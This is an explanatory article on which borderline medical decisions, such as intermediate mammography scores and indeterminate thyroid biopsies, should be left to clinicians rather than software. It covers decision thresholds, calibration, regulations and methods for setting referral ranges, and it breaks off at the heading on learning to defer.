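# Automating borderline medical decisions and the responsibility of clinicians

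## What makes a medical decision borderline

A medical decision is borderline when the facts, expert opinion or the values at stake do not clearly favour one option. Doctors have always dealt with such cases by ordering another test, asking a colleague or discussing the choice with the patient. These cases have become more important now that programs that read mammograms, biopsy slides and other medical data can decide many cases without a doctor, because a hospital that uses them this way has to specify which cases they may decide. Most schemes leave borderline cases to a clinician, partly because errors are more likely in them and partly so that a person can answer for the result.

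A screening mammogram with a middling score is a typical borderline case. Transpara, a commercial program, rates the risk of breast cancer from 1 to 98. Its manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, classes scores up to 42 as low, 43 to 74 as intermediate and 75 or more as elevated. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 screening mammograms that radiologists at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore had read with the program's help. Among the women with intermediate scores, one with a 66 had an invasive cancer, and another with a 70 had only a gel marker left in her breast after an earlier biopsy.

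Several parties could decide such a case. At Johns Hopkins, a single radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests and may disregard the score. Single reading is mainly an American practice. Elsewhere, two radiologists usually read each mammogram and a panel settles their disagreements, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A programme could also let the software recall or clear the woman without a radiologist.

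### The two kinds of error and the decision threshold

A false negative misses a condition that is present, and a false positive finds one that is absent. Moving the cut-off on a score reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Among the 19,287 women in the Johns Hopkins study who had no earlier breast surgery or biopsy marker, 164 had cancer. A cut-off of 75 misses 83 of these cancers and produces 514 false positives, while a cut-off of 43 misses only 13 but produces 6,812 false positives. The lower cut-off therefore catches 70 more cancers but adds 6,298 false positives, about 90 for each additional cancer caught.

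Whether 90 is too many depends on how bad each error is. Pauker and Kassirer turned that judgement into a formula in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, cFP the harm of a false positive and cFN the harm of a false negative. A clinician who acts does harm only if the disease is absent, so the expected harm of acting is (1 − p) × cFP. A clinician who holds back does harm only if the disease is present, so the expected harm of holding back is p × cFN. Acting is better when

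p × cFN > (1 − p) × cFP,

which rearranges to

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The decision threshold is the probability of disease above which acting is better than not acting. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Both harms are differences between outcomes, which is easy to overlook when assigning them values. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much better a sick patient fares with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse a healthy patient fares with treatment than without it. This is equivalent to the version using cFN and cFP, with B as cFN and H as cFP. A severe disease with no useful treatment therefore has a small cFN and a high threshold, because missing it deprives the patient of little benefit.

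Thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Even for a single disease, the threshold falls as the patient becomes sicker, and it varies with the weight that individual clinicians and informed patients give to each risk. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that there is no consensus on how best to measure the threshold. A hospital that writes a threshold into software is therefore putting a number on a judgement about harm, and it can work out that number by using the formula in reverse. Recalling every woman in the intermediate band at Johns Hopkins, for example, makes sense only if missing a cancer is more than 90 times as bad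 as a needless recall.

Often the clinician can also order a test. For such cases, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds. Below the lower one, the clinician should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the clinician should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between them, and the width of that gap depends on how reliable and how risky the test is. Many software schemes similarly define a referral range, a range of scores within which the clinician decides instead of the software. The clinician's reading then takes the place of the test.

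### Calibration

Comparing a case with the threshold requires a probability, and many software scores are not probabilities. For example, a Transpara score of 66 does not mean a 66% chance of cancer. Transpara also has a ten-point scale, and according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, roughly a tenth of all examinations fall at each point. A woman who scores 10 is therefore in roughly the top tenth, but her risk depends on how common cancer is among the women screened.

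Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens. If software gives 1,000 women a 1% risk, about ten of them should have cancer. ScreenPoint expected 4 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the intermediate band, but among women without earlier surgery or markers, the Johns Hopkins radiologists found 10.4. They found 0.6 in the low band, where the company expected 0.25, and 136 in the elevated band, where it expected 167. The software ranked the bands correctly, with far more cancer in each higher band, but its stated probabilities were inaccurate for these women. Some of the gap may come from differences between the women screened in Baltimore and those behind the company's figures. Either way, a hospital with these results and a decision threshold of, say, 0.7% would clear intermediate cases using the manufacturer's figures but recall them using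 its own.

### Probability close to the threshold

In the most familiar borderline case, the probability of disease is so close to the decision threshold that a small change in the estimate would reverse the decision. Breast radiologists have a formal category for such cases in BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system. Category 3, "probably benign", covers findings with a chance of malignancy above zero but no higher than 2%. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) reviews the current version. The usual response to a category 3 finding is another scan after six months, while the usual response to category 4A, which covers risks above 2% and up to 10%, is a biopsy. Radiologists assign category 3 only after a full diagnostic work-up, so they would need to recall a woman with a middling score on a screening mammogram before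 they could assign it.

Under the formula, a 2% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. This ratio is cautious, because a "miss" here is usually a delay of some months with another scan already booked.

Follow-up figures mostly support the 2% limit, though they vary considerably. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites large datasets in which 0.39% of category 3 findings proved malignant after two years, while *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* cites a study that found a rate of 1.86% for findings after recall from screening. The limit does not hold for some patients. Among 1,458 women newly diagnosed with breast cancer, 3.5% had an additional category 3 lesion that was malignant, according to *The underestimated risk of additional ipsilateral BI-RADS 3 lesions*. Radiologists can also overuse the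 category. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that many colleagues who audit their work find they use category 3 at rates of 20% or 30%, when it should be a very small part of their practice.

### Disagreement among experts

In other cases, competent specialists reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Thyroid biopsies are a well-documented example. Pathologists sort the cells from a thyroid nodule into the six categories of the Bethesda system, and 15–30% of results are indeterminate (Li and Wang, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*). Category III, "atypia of undetermined significance", carries an average cancer risk of 22%, with an expected range of 13–30% (*Hashimoto Thyroiditis Modifies the Association Between Nuclear Atypia and Malignancy*). A patient with this result may have a repeat biopsy, a molecular test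 or surgery.

Słowińska-Klencka, Klencki and colleagues (2021), in *Low reproducibility of equivocal categories of the Bethesda System*, gave smears from 213 thyroid nodules to five cytopathologists at three Polish centres, each with at least 15 years' experience. All five chose the same category for only 31 nodules, or 14.6%. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.34. One pathologist put 32% of the smears in category III and another put 74% there. Categories IV to VI normally lead to surgery, and one pathologist placed 67% of the nodules in them while another placed 13%. The study used only smears that had already received an equivocal result in routine practice, so agreement across all thyroid biopsies would be higher. But a scheme for borderline cases would send equivocal smears like these to a pathologist, and the answer would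 depend heavily on which pathologist received them.

Mammography shows the same thing on a much larger scale. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) analysed the screening of 487,118 women in Norway. Two radiologists there score each mammogram independently, then discuss any that either has marked as possibly abnormal, and a third joins if they cannot agree. The paper's counts imply that only one radiologist marked the mammogram as possibly abnormal in 35,818 cases (7.4% of the total), while both did in 14,204. In 23% of the 3,024 cancers that screening detected, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. About 1.9% of the disputed mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis at that screening, so many of them were probably close to the decision threshold as well.

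Agreement tends to improve as findings become clearer. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* measured agreement on breast ultrasound using kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. Kappa was 0.42 for category 3 and 0.65 for category 5, the most suspicious category.

### Missing information and unfamiliar patients

A case can also be borderline because the software lacks something it needs, or because the patient differs from those on whom its developers trained and tested it. The score may still look decisive. At Johns Hopkins, 13.6% of women with an elevated score and no earlier procedures had cancer, compared with 5.5% of those who had had breast surgery and 4.9% of those with a biopsy marker. Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at roughly 8 per 1,000, so a lower cancer rate does not explain the drop. The program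 raised twice as many false alarms in women with earlier procedures, some of them over scars and markers. The two lower percentages are based on only 17 cancers, but the doubling of false alarms is based on thousands of examinations and is hard to dismiss.

Equipment can have a similar effect. Li and Wang describe a test in which software assessed the same 100 thyroid slides from two sets of images. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign case, was 0.978 with slide-scanner images and 0.895 with smartphone photographs. Adding colour variation to the training images raised the smartphone figure to 0.960.

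Sometimes a case has no score, as happened for about a tenth of the Johns Hopkins mammograms. Software defers when it passes a case to a clinician, and abstains when it also withholds its own prediction. Li and Wang recommend that thyroid software that combines several kinds of data be able to abstain when a patient's available data do not support a validated prediction.

### Choices that depend on values

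Some decisions remain open even when the probabilities are as clear as medicine can make them. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a clot in a deep vein. Nearly all of them benefit from taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clotting, for the first three to six months. After that, the risk of another clot falls, and deciding whether to continue the drug means weighing that risk against the risk of serious bleeding.

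The diagnosis in these patients is already certain, so the threshold applies to the probability of a future clot. Treatment is worthwhile when that probability exceeds

RV × H / RRR,

where H is the risk of harm from the drug, RRR is the share of clots that the drug prevents, and RV is how bad the patient considers that harm compared with another clot. Suppose, for illustration, that the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. For a patient who dreads the two equally, the threshold is 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. For one who considers a bleed four times as bad, it is 10%. If both face a 5% risk of another clot, the first should continue the drug and the second should stop, although they agree on every fact. A more accurate prediction would not bring their decisions together.

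### Degrees of automation

The workflow determines how much of this is left to software. The table shows four degrees of automation and what each would mean for the mammogram that scored 66.

| Degree | What the software does | Who decides this case |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives a score and marks suspicious areas | The radiologist, who may disregard both |
| Sorting | Directs each case to a queue or to a number of readers | One radiologist or two, depending on the sorting rule |
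| Partially autonomous reading | Settles some cases alone and leaves the rest to clinicians | A clinician, if 66 lies within the referral range |
| Full autonomy | Settles every case | The software |

In practice the boundaries are less clear. In *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) describe programmes in which software replaces one of the two radiologists. A person still sees every mammogram, but the software's reading counts as a vote, not just as advice. They also describe decision referral, a form of partially autonomous reading in which the software handles the mammograms it can classify with confidence and radiologists read the rest. In a German study of more than a million mammograms, software alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists, but decision referral was more accurate. The society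 nevertheless advised in 2025 that radiologists treat all commercial breast imaging software as an optional aid, and said they may overrule it without giving reasons in their report.

The same product can be used at several of these levels. Johns Hopkins uses Transpara only as an advisory tool. In studies cited by the Swedish cost-effectiveness analysis, Transpara sorted mammograms and, for those with low scores, replaced one of the two radiologists.

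## Reasons for and against leaving borderline cases to clinicians

Supporters of leaving borderline cases to clinicians usually argue that software makes its most serious mistakes in these cases, that clinicians may have information the software lacks, that the patient's wishes matter, and that someone must be accountable for the result. Professional bodies and legislators have turned these arguments into rules. The main objection is that, in seventy years of research, simple statistical rules have predicted outcomes at least as well as clinicians given the same information.

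### The four reasons

Germany's medical association, the Bundesärztekammer, argues in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025) that software has proved effective mainly on common cases that are fairly easy to tell apart. The harder part of diagnosis, in its view, is noticing rare combinations of findings and distinguishing diseases that look alike, such as a cancer and a benign growth that mimics one. Software may classify an unclear case as benign or as a different disease.

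The threshold formula gives this argument some support. If the software's probabilities are accurate, the expected harm of even the better option is greatest at the decision threshold. But a case that is hard for software may be just as hard for a doctor, as equivocal thyroid smears were for the Polish pathologists. A high error rate is a reason to look for help, but a clinician helps only by doing better than the software on those same cases. Some of the software's errors also lie outside the referral range. A few of the cancers at Johns Hopkins had low scores, so referring only higher scores to radiologists would have missed them.

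Clinicians may also have information that the software lacks. They can examine the patient and ask questions, and the Bundesärztekammer adds that doctors often know about social circumstances that can contribute to an illness or affect the choice of treatment. How much this matters depends on the job. A family doctor may know a great deal that no record contains, whereas a radiologist reading screening mammograms works mostly from images that the software can read too. Software is gaining access to more of what doctors know. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) points out that language models can now process detailed electronic health records.

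No prediction can reveal a patient's wishes, such as how much they dread bleeding compared with another clot. That is a good reason for clinicians to talk to the patient, but it does not entitle them to apply their own preferences. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, argues that patients may decide as they like, even against good reasons, whereas doctors have discretion only because it serves the patient's health and wishes. That discretion is not justified where something else serves the patient better, so on this view who should decide depends largely on evidence. If software demonstrably leads to better decisions in a certain kind of case, the essay concludes, doctors have no right to ignore it. They may still depart from its advice when they have arguments that it is wrong for the individual patient.

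The remaining reason is that a patient harmed by a decision should be able to find a person who can explain it and answer for it. A clinician can do this only if they have some real control over the decision. The Tübingen essay sets three conditions: enough information about the software and its output, the skill to use that output in a clinical decision, and the freedom to depart from it. A radiologist who has a few seconds per case and must justify every disagreement to a manager meets none of them fully. Others, including the hospital that set the threshold, can also answer for a decision. The Bundesärztekammer says that individual doctors must not bear the whole burden, and gives manufacturers and hospitals a central role in making the software trustworthy.

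### Rules that reserve decisions for clinicians

The Bundesärztekammer nevertheless insists that responsibility for diagnosis and treatment always lies with a doctor, who may not hand it over to software. Doctors must check whether the software's results are plausible. The association cites the German regulation on lung cancer screening, which requires doctors to read each CT scan first without detection software and then with it.

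Officials of the KBV, which represents the doctors who treat Germany's publicly insured patients, took the same position at an event in January 2026. According to heise online's *AI may assist*, they said that software could check whether a repeat prescription was reasonable, for example from the dose and the date of the last one, but that a doctor must make the decision. This position extends well beyond borderline cases, since many repeat prescriptions are not borderline. By contrast, a pilot project that began in Utah in late 2025 lets software renew certain prescriptions for chronically ill patients without a doctor.

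The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a similar principle in June 2026. Its policy describes AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and opposes letting insurers replace a physician's review with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems when they decide what to cover. The policy does not bind hospitals or insurers.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a legal right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule has exceptions, but if the decision uses health data, they generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A refusal of treatment would plausibly count as a significant effect. A clinician's signature may not be enough to avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit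 agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another party relies heavily on it. A hospital whose clinicians almost always follow a score could face the same argument.

Several US states restrict how insurers use software to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from relying solely on software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Under the law, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed provider may make the final decision, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's HB 2175 requires a physician to conduct an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment" before a denial, Fox News reported. Washington's SB 5395, listed in Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health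 insurance state laws passed in 2026*, took effect in June 2026. It allows only licensed professionals to issue denials and requires insurers to report how many requests they denied with the help of AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

These laws do not protect everyone. Monahan (2026) explains in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, overrides much state law and offers patients only limited remedies.

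None of these rules singles out borderline cases. The German associations reserve every medical decision for a doctor, however clear the case, and the state laws do the same for denials. Under a law like California's, an insurer's software may approve a borderline request on its own but may not reject one that plainly fails the criteria. Treating denials more strictly makes sense if a wrongful denial is much worse for a patient than a wrongful approval. But a hospital or insurer cannot comply just by choosing a sensible referral range, because some clear cases need a clinician as well.

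### The statistical case against clinical judgement

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions made by a fixed rule with those made by an expert who weighed the same information informally. He concluded that, for questions with a few possible answers, the rule would do at least as well as the expert.

Recht describes one of the earliest comparisons, which concerned parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 factors, such as age and whether he had held a job, and counted the points in his favour. Of the men the count predicted would keep to their parole, 86% did so, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of those it predicted would violate parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists did no better than the count even though they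 avoided borderline cases by labelling those men "uncertain", while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews gave similar results. Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons in 2000. They counted a difference of at least five percentage points in accuracy as substantial. The mechanical method was substantially better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons in 2006 and found that 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians. Even a tie is a strong argument for the rule, which is cheaper and gives the same answer every time. But because many of the results were ties, they do not show that clinicians predict badly.

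Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average accuracy. Take all patients with the same recorded data, and let q be the share of them who have the disease. A rule has to give them all the same predicted probability, p. Suppose the penalty for each prediction is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. The average penalty in the group is then

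q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²,

which is smallest when p = q. The best prediction is therefore the group's own rate of disease, which a statistical rule estimates from earlier patients. If that estimate is right, a clinician who gives different predictions to patients with the same data will increase the average penalty, unless the differences reflect something outside the data.

Inconsistent judgement has this effect, and clinicians are least consistent in close cases. The Polish pathologists disagreed about identical thyroid smears, so the differences came from the pathologists, not the patients.

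In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a rule tend to see too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found something similar in testing for heart attacks. The study used a model to predict each patient's risk, then checked what happened to patients when doctors' testing decisions departed from the model. Doctors tested patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and failed to test others who needed it. Financial incentives cannot easily explain both errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain.

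### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl recognised an important exception. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the table. Clinicians often defend overrides similarly, by saying that the patient has some feature the software could not take into account.

Meehl's answer was to check such claims like any other prediction. If a clinician says that a case is different, the test is how often that clinician has been right when saying so before. To tell useful exceptions from mistakes, a hospital needs to record each override with its reason and compare the outcomes with what the software recommended.

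Exceptions are easier to accept when they rest on facts that are easy to verify and have predictable effects. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and it is almost certain to affect the person's evening. The same reasoning applies to the gel marker in the breast of the Johns Hopkins patient who scored 70, and to an allergy to the recommended drug. A doctor's impression that a patient "looks unwell" is harder to verify, and its effect is less certain. It may still be informative, but a hospital would need data on many such patients to find out.

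Meehl's result also has limits. It applies to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data, and Meehl considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. It also depends on future patients resembling past ones. Recht notes that populations change and that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years. Heavy reliance on rules can also erode the expertise that clinicians need to notice when a rule has gone wrong. Recht objects more broadly that averages leave things out. A doctor may consider benefits to the individual that the chosen measure of success omits.

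### What a review is worth at the decision threshold

Another argument against leaving borderline cases to clinicians is that treating and not treating have the same expected harm at the decision threshold, so it should not matter who chooses.

Suppose that missing the disease causes 9 units of harm and treating a healthy patient causes 1, which puts the threshold for treatment at a 10% probability of disease. For a patient with exactly that probability, the expected harm is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 without treatment and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with it. Deciding by coin toss would also give an expected harm of 0.9.

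Suppose a clinician reviews the case and correctly identifies 80% of patients with the disease (80% sensitivity) and 80% of those without it (80% specificity). If the hospital follows the review, missed disease contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.18 to the expected loss and needless treatment contributes 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18. The total is 0.36, so the review removes 60% of the expected loss.

The same review is useless for patients far enough from the threshold, as the table shows.

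| Probability of disease | Expected loss without treatment | Expected loss with treatment | Expected loss if the review always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If a patient's initial probability of disease is 1%, a positive review raises it only to about 4%, which is still below the threshold. If it is 50%, a negative review lowers it only to 20%, which is still above the threshold. The review should not change either decision, and letting it do so would more than double the expected loss in the first case and double it in the second. With these figures, the review can improve decisions only for patients whose initial probability is between about 3% and 31%. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for ordering a test define the same kind of interval. The interval is narrower if the review itself has a cost.

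The choice alone therefore matters little at the threshold, but new information is worth more there than anywhere else. The case for using a clinician depends on the clinician having information that the software's score does not capture. The calculation assumes this, because it takes the review to be 80% accurate among patients to whom the software has given the same probability. A clinician who is right about 80% of all patients may get much of that accuracy from easy cases. If sensitivity and specificity among the borderline patients are only 60%, the expected loss is 0.72, and the review saves a third as much as before. If the clinician's opinion adds nothing to the software's score, the loss stays at 0.9 despite the cost of the review.

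A hospital that wants to know whether its reviews are worthwhile should measure clinicians' accuracy for cases within the referral range, because their accuracy across all patients can be misleading.

### Whether clinicians add information

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of new information in the records of 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps with this decision by turning nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They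 counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

On average, the score did slightly better than the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients. Its sensitivity would have been 98%, compared with the doctors' 99%. Both methods admitted many patients unnecessarily to miss very few who needed care.

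The doctors nevertheless knew something that the score did not capture. Among patients with the same score, those they admitted were generally more likely to have a bad outcome than those they sent home. This was true just above and just below the recommended cut-off, where a review is most useful. Admission could explain part of the link by making treatment more likely, but a separate specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. The researchers then sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees using the same nine facts could not usefully divide further. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups.

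When the researchers added the doctors' decisions to the statistical prediction for every patient, the average squared error fell only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136 among the 724 patients set aside for testing. This difference could be due to chance.

A selective policy looked more promising. It left the decision to doctors in only one of the seven groups, where their judgement added most, and applied a fixed decision to everyone in each of the others. It automated 86% of decisions and cut unnecessary admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of the patients who did not need to stay. Its sensitivity was 97.4%, below both the doctors' 99.7% and the 99% that guidelines expect. The researchers also highlighted this policy after comparing 2,187 possible ones on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on other patients.

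These results are compatible with Mullainathan and Obermeyer's. Doctors can have useful information that a model lacks and still weigh the rest of the evidence badly. Someone setting up a scheme should therefore look for cases where clinicians' judgements add to the software's prediction, and not assume that every case with a middling score is one of them.

### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

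A clinician with useful information may use it poorly when software also gives advice on the case. In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, proposed separate roles for software and radiologists in the journal *Radiology*. Several studies had found that doctors with AI assistance did not achieve the gains many people expected. Radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", Rajpurkar said in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

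Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways of dividing work between software and radiologists. Software can go first, for example by gathering the relevant history from a patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the software to draft the report and suggest follow-up. Or a hospital can assign each case to software, a radiologist or both, depending on how complex and clear it is. In this third arrangement, a form of partially autonomous reading, software might clear normal scans and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix the three, and call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also want a system of clinical certification, perhaps run by independent bodies. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder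 of a2z Radiology AI, as Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* mentions.

Allocating whole cases to software conflicts with the positions of several professional bodies. The Bundesärztekammer requires a doctor to check the software's results, and the AMA and the European Society of Breast Imaging want software to remain an aid. A radiologist who never sees a case also cannot notice an unusual detail that makes the software's result wrong, so the scheme depends on the software correctly selecting which cases to pass on. The false alarms over scars and markers at Johns Hopkins suggest how hard that can be.

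In borderline cases, a radiologist who reads a scan without seeing the software's score is more likely to add new information, because they cannot simply repeat the score. A hospital can get this benefit and still use assisted reading. The German rule for lung cancer screening, for example, secures an independent opinion by having the first reading done without the software.

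## Choosing which cases the software refers to a clinician

A referral range should contain the cases in which a clinician's review is likely to improve the decision. A hospital can set one up in five steps:

1. State how much harm each kind of error does.
2. Check the software's calibration on local patients.
3. Calculate the range of probabilities in which a review is worth its cost.
4. Test that range on past cases.
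5. Audit the cases that the software settles alone.

Researchers have also developed methods that learn from past cases which new ones to refer. These methods can replace the third step, but a hospital that uses them still needs the other four.

### Harms and calibration

The hospital first needs to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless treatment, because this ratio determines the decision threshold, and the referral range lies around that threshold. It can ask clinicians and patients how many needless treatments they would accept to prevent one missed case. It can also infer this ratio from a rule it already follows, such as the 2% limit for "probably benign" breast findings. People will give different answers, so the hospital can calculate a referral range for each plausible ratio and refer any case that falls within at least one range.

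To check calibration, the hospital groups past patients by score and compares the probability the software gave each group with the share who turned out to have the disease. It should use its own patients, since local rates can differ from the manufacturer's estimates. At Johns Hopkins, cancer was more than twice as common in the intermediate band as the manufacturer expected. If the figures differ, the hospital can use the local rate for each band instead, provided it has enough cases to estimate that rate precisely. When 10 of 1,000 patients in a band have cancer, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%.

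*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) explains that poor calibration misdirects referrals. Errors get too little scrutiny when the software is overconfident, and clinicians receive cases it could have settled when it is underconfident. Two equally accurate programs can also differ greatly in how useful they are for referral if only one of them reports lower confidence on the cases it gets wrong.

### Calculating the range

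Suppose, as before, that a missed disease causes 9 units of harm and a needless treatment causes 1, so the threshold is 10%. Let s be the reviewer's sensitivity, c the reviewer's specificity and k the cost of a review in the same units. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected losses are:

without treatment: 9p

with treatment: 1 − p

if the review decides: 9p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − c) + k

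A review is worthwhile when the last of these is smaller than both of the others. Solving for p gives the two ends of the range:

lower limit = (1 − c + k) / (9s + 1 − c)

upper limit = (c − k) / (c + 9(1 − s))

If a review is 80% sensitive and 80% specific and carries no loss of its own, the limits are 0.2/7.4, or 2.7%, and 0.8/2.6, or 30.8%. Outside these limits, a review should not change the decision. If each review carries a loss of 0.1 units, a tenth of the loss from a needless treatment, the range narrows to between 4.1% and 26.9%.

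| Reviewer's sensitivity and specificity | Range if the review is free | Range if the review costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% to 50.0% | 2.4% to 44.4% |
| 80% | 2.7% to 30.8% | 4.1% to 26.9% |
| 60% | 6.9% to 14.3% | 8.6% to 11.9% |

The reviewer's accuracy affects the range of cases worth referring far more than the cost of a review does. With a reviewer who is 60% accurate, most of the cases that an 80% accurate reviewer should see are better left to the software, and if a review costs more than 0.18 units, no case is worth referring.

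If the ratio of harms is different, it replaces the 9 in both formulas. If a missed disease is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is 5% and the free 80% reviewer is useful when the probability of disease is between 1.3% and 17.4%. A hospital whose staff cannot agree whether the ratio is 9 or 19 could refer every case from 1.3% to 30.8%, which covers the useful range for both ratios.

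The range alone doesn't show how many patients fall inside it. If there are more than the clinicians can review properly, the hospital can raise k until the number is manageable. This first removes the cases at the edges of the range, where a review achieves least.

### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's, so that the reviewer is as accurate for patients with misleading scores as for everyone else. This is often untrue when the reviewer and the software read the same image. A tumour hidden by dense breast tissue is hard for either to see, and a scar that looks like a tumour can mislead both.

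*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much it can matter when two decision-makers tend to be wrong in the same cases. The first is wrong in 20% of cases. The second is wrong in 10% of the cases that the first gets right and 60% of those that the first gets wrong, so its overall error rate is also 20% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6). Both are wrong in 12% of cases, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, and the second corrects only 40% of the first's errors instead of 80%.

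The referral range also narrows when the reviewer tends to make the same errors as the software. If the reviewer who is 80% accurate finds only 60% of diseased patients with low scores, the lower limit rises from 2.7% to 3.6%. If the reviewer correctly clears only 60% of healthy patients with high scores, the upper limit falls from 30.8% to 25%. A hospital can account for this by measuring reviewers' accuracy at each score level and using those figures in the formulas. It can also give the reviewer something the software did not have, such as earlier scans, an ultrasound or the chance to examine the patient.

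### Chow's rule

The oldest standard method is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for machines that classify patterns. It assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a fixed loss of d to every referral. The machine accepts the most probable answer if its probability is at least 1 − d, and otherwise refers the case. With d at 0.1, software choosing between "disease" and "no disease" would refer every patient whose probability of disease is between 10% and 90%.

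The same reasoning works with unequal harms. In the running example, the software's better option has an expected loss of 9p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and it should refer the case when that loss exceeds d. At a probability of 10%, a free review by the 80% reviewer has an expected loss of 0.36. If d is set to that value, the software should refer cases with probabilities between 4% and 64%. The upper end of this range is about twice as high as the one calculated above.

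The difference arises because Chow's rule treats a referral as equally good for every case. For a patient with a 50% probability of disease, treating at once has an expected loss of 0.5. The rule refers this patient because 0.5 is more than 0.36. But review has an expected loss of 1.00 at that probability, because the reviewer would send home a fifth of the ill patients. Chow's rule works well if a referral leads to a nearly perfect test, but if it leads to a fallible clinician, the hospital also needs to know how well that clinician would judge the particular case.

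### Learning to defer

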